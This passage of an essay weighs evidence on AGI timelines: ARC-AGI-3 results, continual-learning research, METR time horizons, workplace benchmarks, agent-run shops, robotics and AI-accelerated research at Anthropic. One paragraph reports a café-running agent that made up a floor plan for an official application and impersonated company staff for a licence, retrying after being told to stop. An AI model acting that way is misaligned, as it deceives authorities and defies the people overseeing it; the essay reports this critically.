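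The standard harness arguably handicaps the model. A person playing the same game remembers why she pressed the last key, and she would do much worse if she lost her memory after each move and had only a notepad to rely on. OpenAI's settings also contain no hints about the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke built for a few public games. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's 99.9% score was on private games that OpenAI had not seen, and the run cost less than the standard one.

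The other reading is that knowing what to write down is part of intelligence. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. Astra could have saved what it needed but often failed to. A harness can keep nearly everything from a 20-minute game but not from a year of work, so any system working that long would have to choose what to save.

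The 99.9% result is the better evidence on the narrower question of whether a model can master an unfamiliar game in one sitting, because the test conditions were closer to those of the human players. At maximum effort on OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it admits that it was wrong.

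### Whether the games were new to the models

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 could also come partly from training on similar games. Developers had four months with the public games before Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and they can generate similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules before making a move in a puzzle built from common game mechanics, but scored below Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

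Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from his puzzles what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that broader gains in reasoning are still possible and that a few puzzles aren't enough to decide the question. Kamradt was more positive about Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him as calling it a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments.

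GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. When companies began to describe it as AGI, ARC Prize repeated its warning that a top score doesn't prove AGI and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no surprises once the player understands them, which is rarely true of a job. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints that the model repeats steps in loops during long tasks. The complaints are anecdotal, but they concern a kind of work that short games don't cover.

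### Why learning stops when training ends

Playing a game does not change Astra's parameters. Whatever it worked out during the game exists only in the text and temporary calculations that the harness keeps. Once the harness drops these, the next copy of Astra starts without them, whereas a person playing a second game would remember the first.

Developers have several reasons to keep a model's parameters, or weights, fixed after release. One set of parameters serves millions of users, and giving each user a separate, changing set would cost far more. A model that changed every day would also need new safety tests every day, and a malicious user could train it to behave badly. Users also provide too little feedback for the usual training methods. A customer might say only "not like that", while training normally uses thousands of graded answers.

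A more basic difficulty is what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on a new task can make it fail an old one. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. The old task needs a + b to equal 10, and training has set both to 5. A new task needs a to equal 8. Training on the new task moves a to 8 but leaves b at 5, so the sum becomes 13 and the model fails the old task. Values of 8 and 2 would satisfy both tasks, but nothing in the new examples pushes b towards 2. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but then every small lesson requires a lot of extra training.

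Companies work around this in several ways. The simplest is to give the model a long context, which is the text it can take into account at once. A model can learn a lot from its context, as the ARC games show, but an agent that reads and writes 50,000 fragments an hour would fill a context of a million fragments in 20 hours. After that, the harness has to summarise or drop something. Saved notes and search tools, often called retrieval, extend the record further, provided the agent saves the right things and later looks for them. A company can also collect examples from its staff and train a new version of the model every few weeks or months. This produces lasting change, but it is unlike learning on the job because engineers have to choose the examples and check the result.

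Notes can store skills as well as facts. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. A later copy of the model could use these programs without having to work out the rules again. This is probably the best support so far for Brockman's view that a system can learn without changing its parameters. But a manager's taste in reports is harder to write as a program than the rules of a maze.

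### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton and Erdil, made the best-known case that this gap keeps models from doing most jobs. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), he wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did a passable job at first but never got better. He couldn't teach them his preferences as he would teach an employee, who notices what went wrong and picks up small improvements over months.

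He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting one student try, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any office work by 2032. He expected the effect to be sudden once AI could learn this way, because copies of one model working throughout the economy could pool what they learned.

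The argument is strong for an executive's assistant and weaker for a contract translator, who can do good work for a client she has never met. It also depends on how much of a job's unwritten knowledge someone could write down if an agent kept asking. Patel's saxophone example assumes that very little could be written down, but a bookkeeper might be able to write down most of it.

Patel has since revised his view. In December 2025 he wrote that continual learning would probably arrive gradually. He expected AI companies to release something under that name in 2026 but thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. In November 2026 thezvi listed him among the people who had moved their dates earlier after a report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. Faster research would be a reason to expect human-level learning on the job sooner, but it is not evidence that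 any system can already do it.

### Experiments that change the parameters

Some researchers let a model's parameters change while it is in use. In the 2024 ARC competition, teams had a model practise on altered copies of a puzzle's own examples, such as rotated or recoloured ones, before it answered. This method, called test-time training, reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In the 2025 competition, a team from Nvidia won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 by combining it with many artificial puzzles. These systems learned from a handful of examples, but they were not meant to improve lastingly, because a change that suits one puzzle is of little use for the next.

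In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to get a model to retain what it learned. They gave it a short passage, had it write out facts and implications in its own words, and trained it on what it had written. They then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model answered 33.5% correctly when trained on the passage itself, and 47% when trained on its own study material after being rewarded for making that material more useful. But when it studied many passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

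*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Jessy Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce forgetting. The model has a large bank of memory slots, and learning a new fact changes only the few slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. After the model learned new facts, its score on older general questions fell by 89% with ordinary training, 71% with a common method that needs less computation, and 11% with the memory slots. It learned the new facts equally well with the memory slots.

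In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported another approach in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A model usually does a task better with a worked example in its prompt. Shenfeld's team used the model with the example to teach the same model without it, which moved the skill from the prompt into the parameters. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

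These results make continual learning look less mysterious than it did in early 2025. But the researchers chose what the models should learn and supplied clean facts or demonstrations. An employee, by contrast, has to notice for herself that a remark in a meeting was a correction, decide how widely it applies, and drop it if the manager changes his mind.

### A test of learning on the job

A convincing test would put a system and a group of new human employees to work in the same unfamiliar office for six months. The office's procedures would be absent from any training data, and managers would give everyone the same ordinary feedback. If the people went from 20 mistakes per hundred tasks in the first week to four by the third month, the system would have to improve about as much from about as many corrections, without engineers retraining it by hand.

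Researchers would also need to give a fresh copy of the same model the month-six tasks. If the fresh copy did just as well, the tasks had become easier or the model had been good enough from the start, and the experienced system had learned nothing in six months. They should also retest the experienced system on its old skills, in case it had forgotten them while learning new ones. The system could store what it learned in parameters, notes or programs. The most informative results would come from the months after its context had filled up many times over, when a system that can't choose what to keep would stop improving while the people went on getting better.

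## Whether test results carry over to real work

Testing an AI agent in an office for six months would be slow and expensive, and nearly all tests of agents are much shorter. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Forecasters like this measure because it is expressed in hours and has grown exponentially since 2019. But a long time horizon predicts success in a job only if the job resembles METR's tasks.

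### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) describes METR's method. METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the result is right.

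As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the researchers then run each model several times on every task and fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

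The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent keeps running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when agents finish a task, they are usually several times faster than a person would be. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. An example of what METR means by a long task is debugging a complex program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

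| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The four values in minutes come from METR (2026), which described a larger set of 228 tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to 20%. The figure for Astra comes from a set with longer tasks that METR introduced in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months from the news site The Information.

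METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimating a horizon requires failures as well as successes, and the best models had few tasks left that they failed. The lengths of the long tasks were also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more and had estimated the other 26. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for the horizon ran from under three hours to about twelve.

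The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR added tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time was then 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

The date when models can do month-long tasks depends on the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, and going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, models would get there about 14 months after Mythos Preview, in May 2027. At seven months per doubling, they would take 24 months and get there in March 2028. If Astra really had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the date is April 2027. All three dates are for a 50% chance of success at tasks like METR's.

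William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such straight lines. It reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily above and below that range. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the fast growth since 2024 may come from the choice to measure progress in human task time. This can't explain the growth since GPT-5.

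### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

An employer would seldom accept work that fails half the time. If an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success is 0.5^(t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time when t/h is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon.

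On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. Its success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies, so the model does worse than expected on short tasks and better on long ones. For tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies 6% success, while a METR curve with Opus 4.5's slope gives about 30%.

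This is probably because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps with the mixed group if someone can recognise a good result, but it doesn't help with the tasks the agent always fails. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks those are has to check everything.

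METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

### Tidy tasks and untidy ones

METR's human testers start each task knowing nothing about the project, as a freelancer or new employee would. A task that takes them two hours would therefore take less time for someone who has maintained the same program for years. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence recorded in July, that an experienced employee might sometimes need only a tenth of the time.

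METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, using less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

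In November METR tried to measure some of what its earlier tasks left out (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't find any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, and many capable people would also fail to design a test that METR wanted to use. Still, the same update found that models' horizons on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially, so the gap between those tasks and these isn't due to old models.

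Figures from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison with ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A METR-style curve through those two points for each month, placed at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons for real work:

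| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents could do more of the long jobs but did not become much more reliable on the short ones. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range that OpenAI's figures cover.

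Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reaches a similar conclusion by his own calculation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible instructions from researchers and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates that convert capability index scores into METR horizons are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than his figure for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

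A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If real-work horizons doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark horizons in 20 months. If they grow more slowly, the gap could last for decades, so the growth rate matters more than the present gap. The internal figures may understate growth, because researchers choose what to delegate and probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which can keep the success rate flat. To check this, OpenAI would have to give new agents a random sample of the tasks it gave the old ones.

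### From a single assignment to a month of office work

The most favourable results come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of separate assignments from 44 occupations, including estate agent and financial adviser. Experienced professionals wrote the assignments, and graders compare a model's work with a professional's. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models won about 40% of the comparisons. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

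People graded the work in the original study, but AI models graded it for the newer results. AI graders may favor the style of other models, but less than a year earlier they still preferred the professionals' work, so the improvement is probably real even if the final margin is too large. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2 from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor, but that gain does not show how either model compares with a professional.

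GDPval also leaves out a large part of most jobs. Before the model starts a task, someone has already decided what the client needs, chosen the relevant files and written the instructions. An employee often spends more time on these steps than on writing the report, and learns only later whether she chose the right question.

Reliability is a separate problem, even on clear questions. In a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt. A manager who asked each question only once might well trust the answers, without seeing that more than a third of the questions produced at least one mistake in five attempts.

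OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer as an office worker does, by looking at the screen and using ordinary programs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes a task, but that score includes partial credit, so the two figures don't show how much better Astra is. An agent could score 70% with partial credit by finishing 70% of the tasks, or by getting 70% of the way through every task and finishing none. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because it uses the same partial-credit measure. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes a task, so Astra's gain in speed was much larger than its gain in score.

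The same arithmetic applies to AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management. The agent has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and satisfy people who want different things. Fable 5, which easily beat professionals on GDPval, met every requirement in only about 3% of the tasks, Wiblin reports. It could still be good at each part. If a task had 50 independent requirements and the model met each one 93% of the time, it would meet all 50 just under 3% of the time. How useful the result is depends on how quickly a person can find the few requirements the model missed. That may take ten minutes in a slide presentation, but an engineer might have to redo a whole safety calculation to find them.

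Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index (2025) from 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Reviewers compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the researchers published the index in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for only 2.5% of the projects. Many submissions were incomplete, and some contained files that wouldn't open. This result predates the agents that impressed programmers at the end of 2025, so it is useful as a baseline for measuring progress but doesn't describe systems like Astra well.

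In a more recent trial, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of the newest models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is small and has demanding standards, so the result might not apply to an insurance office. But its staff know what good work looks like in their own field, which is hard for an outside grader to judge.

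OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work, which people are usually paid to do as part of a job, rarely as separate assignments with perfect instructions. GDPval is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the definition, and the low full-completion scores are stronger evidence that it doesn't. The DeepMind grid is easier to meet because a system could qualify as "Competent AGI" one task at a time, and the GDPval results suggest that the best models are close to that level or have reached it.

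### Agents that run shops and events

Some researchers have put agents in charge of a whole business. The simplest version is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as it can from a vending machine. According to Wiblin, models ended with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy is odd, though, because it involves bargaining suppliers down to almost nothing and selling only expensive items. Some newer models also earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically.

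In a project called AI Village, agents work on public projects, alone or in teams. They raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, got 23 people to come to an event in a San Francisco park and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. An enthusiastic student volunteer might match most of these results, although she couldn't work on all the projects at once. Early agents forgot what they were doing and needed people to step in. Later ones stayed on task but spent too much time planning.

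The company Andon Labs went further and gave agents real premises. In Stockholm, an agent named Mona runs a café with two human baristas, whom it manages through a messaging service. It arranged electricity and broadband, applied for outdoor seating and usually orders the day's food on time. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has nowhere to cook them, and made up the floor plan it sent with the seating application. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

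Mona's café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries in its first two months, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. At that rate, the remaining money would last about a week. In San Francisco, a Claude-based agent named Luna runs a shop whose balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no strategic planning. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras up for sale.

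Neither business was compared with an identical one run by a person, so the losses can't show how far the agents fall short of people. Many new cafés lose money and close. The agents' mistakes are better evidence. Most people couldn't make a profit from a café in an expensive city, but most could remember to order the milk and would know not to invent a floor plan for the police. These failures of judgement and consistency, unlike the losses alone, are therefore evidence that the agents don't meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI, which requires what people can typically do, or Hassabis's stricter definition.

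Wiblin thinks the agents have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He wants to know whether the gap between tidy and messy work is growing or shrinking, but notes that nobody has a common scale for the two. Andon Labs could get around this at the café by keeping the premises, budget and rules the same, replacing the model every six months, and comparing the accounts and the list of mistakes.

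### What happens when people work with AI

An agent that can't do a whole job may still greatly speed up the person who does it, but people are poor judges of whether it has. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Their tools predated the improvement in agents at the end of that year.

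He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that they made 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers review before accepting it. Pull requests range from spelling corrections to new payment systems, so their number is only a rough measure of output. An agent that splits its work into smaller pieces also raises the count without producing more.

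Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases, the finished versions developers make available, by only 30%. Downloads didn't increase to match.

A simple model can account for most of that difference. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, of what it was. The team can then release about 30% more. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the team could release only 56% more. But the difference might have other causes, such as the extra code going into unfinished projects or needing more repairs. The model also assumes that developers don't reorganise their work around agents, whereas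 factory owners eventually reorganised theirs around electric motors.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to compare newer models with older ones. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot, and its task belongs with the tidy ones because success can be checked by timing the program. Its advantage is that it measures people and a model together, which is how most firms use AI.

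The productivity studies are better evidence about AI's economic value than about whether AGI exists. Spreadsheet programs also make accountants faster, but they are not considered generally intelligent. OpenAI's definition depends on how much valuable work systems finish without a person, which a doubling of pull requests does not measure.

### Robots, coffee and driverless cars

The difference between controlled and ordinary settings is clearest in physical work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The result is impressive, but the parts are familiar and engineers have arranged everything around the task. A 96% success rate also means one failure in 25, and such failures add up over a job with many steps, as they do for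 AI agents doing office work.

A robot in an unfamiliar home doesn't know where anything is. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 partly on data from about a hundred homes, then tested it on robots in homes that weren't in the data. The robots put dishes in the sink, made beds and picked clothes up off the floor, though they sometimes couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles. The company found that robots did better in new homes as it added more homes to the training data. With about a hundred, they did almost as well as robots trained in the test home itself. This gives some support to the view that robots mainly need more varied data.

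Later that year, the company's robots made espresso with a professional machine for most of a day. In January 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure released a video of one of its robots unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without human control. These jobs are longer and harder than putting a plate in a sink, but the companies chose the machines and kitchens and reported the results themselves.

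None of these demonstrations is the coffee test, which takes place in a home the robot has never seen. A robot that has practised on one espresso machine doesn't need to work out how another one opens or search for the cups. The test's ban on physical help also matters, because some companies use remote operators. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it planned for employees to steer the robot through chores it had not learned. Making coffee this way shows that a robot's hands are good enough, but not that it can work out what to do by itself.

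Driverless cars have got much further. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2020 Waymo opened a ride service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities, and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo was assessing its own product, and serious crashes are so rare that the exact figure is uncertain. But the cars drove in ordinary traffic on public streets, so this is much stronger evidence than a demonstration.

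Self-driving cars also show that a system that performs very well on ordinary days can fail when something unusual happens. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Most human drivers can work out how to cross a junction in that situation without help. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many of them sent requests to the company's remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, cars stopped at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

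Driverless cars are narrow AI however safe they become, so they don't meet any of the definitions of AGI. Progress in homes and on streets matters for Minsky's definition, and for OpenAI's if it covers manual work. Under Hassabis's and Legg's definitions, a robot's clumsy grip isn't evidence against its being AGI, but an inability to work out where the owner might keep the cups is.

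## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies already let agents do much of their programming. AI research suits agents better than most jobs do, because researchers work on computers, a program can often check the result, and the people who use the agents also train them and can fix what goes wrong. AI research also affects the date of AGI more than any other job does. Forecasters who extend past trends assume that research will continue at its past pace, so they will underestimate future progress if AI systems take over part of the research.

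In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is intellectual work. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones, with less and less human involvement. AI can speed up a company's research well before that point by helping human researchers get more done.

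### What a faster pace does to the date

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AGI is still ten years away at the old pace of progress.

| Pace from now on | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| The old pace | 10 |
| 1.4 times the old pace, constant | 7.1 |
| Twice the old pace, constant | 5 |
| Twice the old pace at first, doubling every year | 2.2 |

In the last row, the pace after t years is 2 × 2^t. Total progress by year T is therefore 2(2^T − 1)/ln 2, which reaches ten when T is about 2.2.

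Whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising matters more to the arrival of AGI than whether it has doubled once. If AGI were forty years away at the old pace, a single doubling would cut the wait to twenty years. If the pace then kept doubling every year, the wait would be only 3.9 years. Two people who put AGI ten and forty years away at the old pace would then disagree by less than two years about when it arrives.

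The table also treats progress as a single quantity. If AGI needs four more years of progress in mathematics and coding and ten more in learning on the job, doubling the pace in mathematics and coding alone does not change the date.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews and examined records of computing power, staffing, spending on agents and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

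METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was published on 5 November 2026. Its main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Analysts can get a ratio like this by fitting one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the slopes. The result can depend heavily on the date. In April 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic got a ratio of 1.86 when it started the new line at Claude Opus 4.5. Starting at Opus 4.6 gave 4.28, because a single jump over two months then set the slope. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored close to the old line, so at that time one unusually strong model could still explain the change.

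METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 given in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. That fits Epoch's public index, which showed no clear break from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

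Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration never happened. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are, in which case the combined figure may understate Anthropic's gains. The 1.4 deserves a good deal of weight in forecasts of when anyone will build AGI, because that date depends on the best models from any company.

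Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. In the ten-year example, a figure of 1.3 gives 7.7 years and a figure of 3 gives 3.3 years.

The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. They add that METR may be overstating the acceleration if messier work has not sped up as well. Most of the abilities that agents lacked in the café and in Epoch's office are the kind that messier work requires. Some of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes recent growth harder to measure. However, METR notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than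 the models' real-world effects.

### Where the extra speed came from

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI Anthropic would work at about 1.2 times its old pace. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

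Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. According to Epoch AI, the 2024 acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models. METR needed evidence from inside the company to distinguish such causes from the work of AI assistants.

METR's staff had reason to be surprised by a doubling. Improvements become harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so doubling the pace without faster growth in computing power would require other inputs to grow a great deal. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly growth in effective compute at a factor of 3.75 from hardware and spending together and a factor of 3 from better algorithms, for a total of 11.25. If abilities rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, a company that makes two years' progress in one year needs a factor of 11.25², or about 127. If hardware and spending still contribute 3.75,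 algorithms have to supply a factor of 34 a year, up from 3, which makes algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast on the logarithmic scale. Reaching 1.4 times the current overall pace would require algorithms to improve only 1.9 times as fast.

Those factors are industry-wide and may not fit Anthropic. METR saw the company's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help to check the calculation, but Anthropic redacted them. The company had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for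 going faster.

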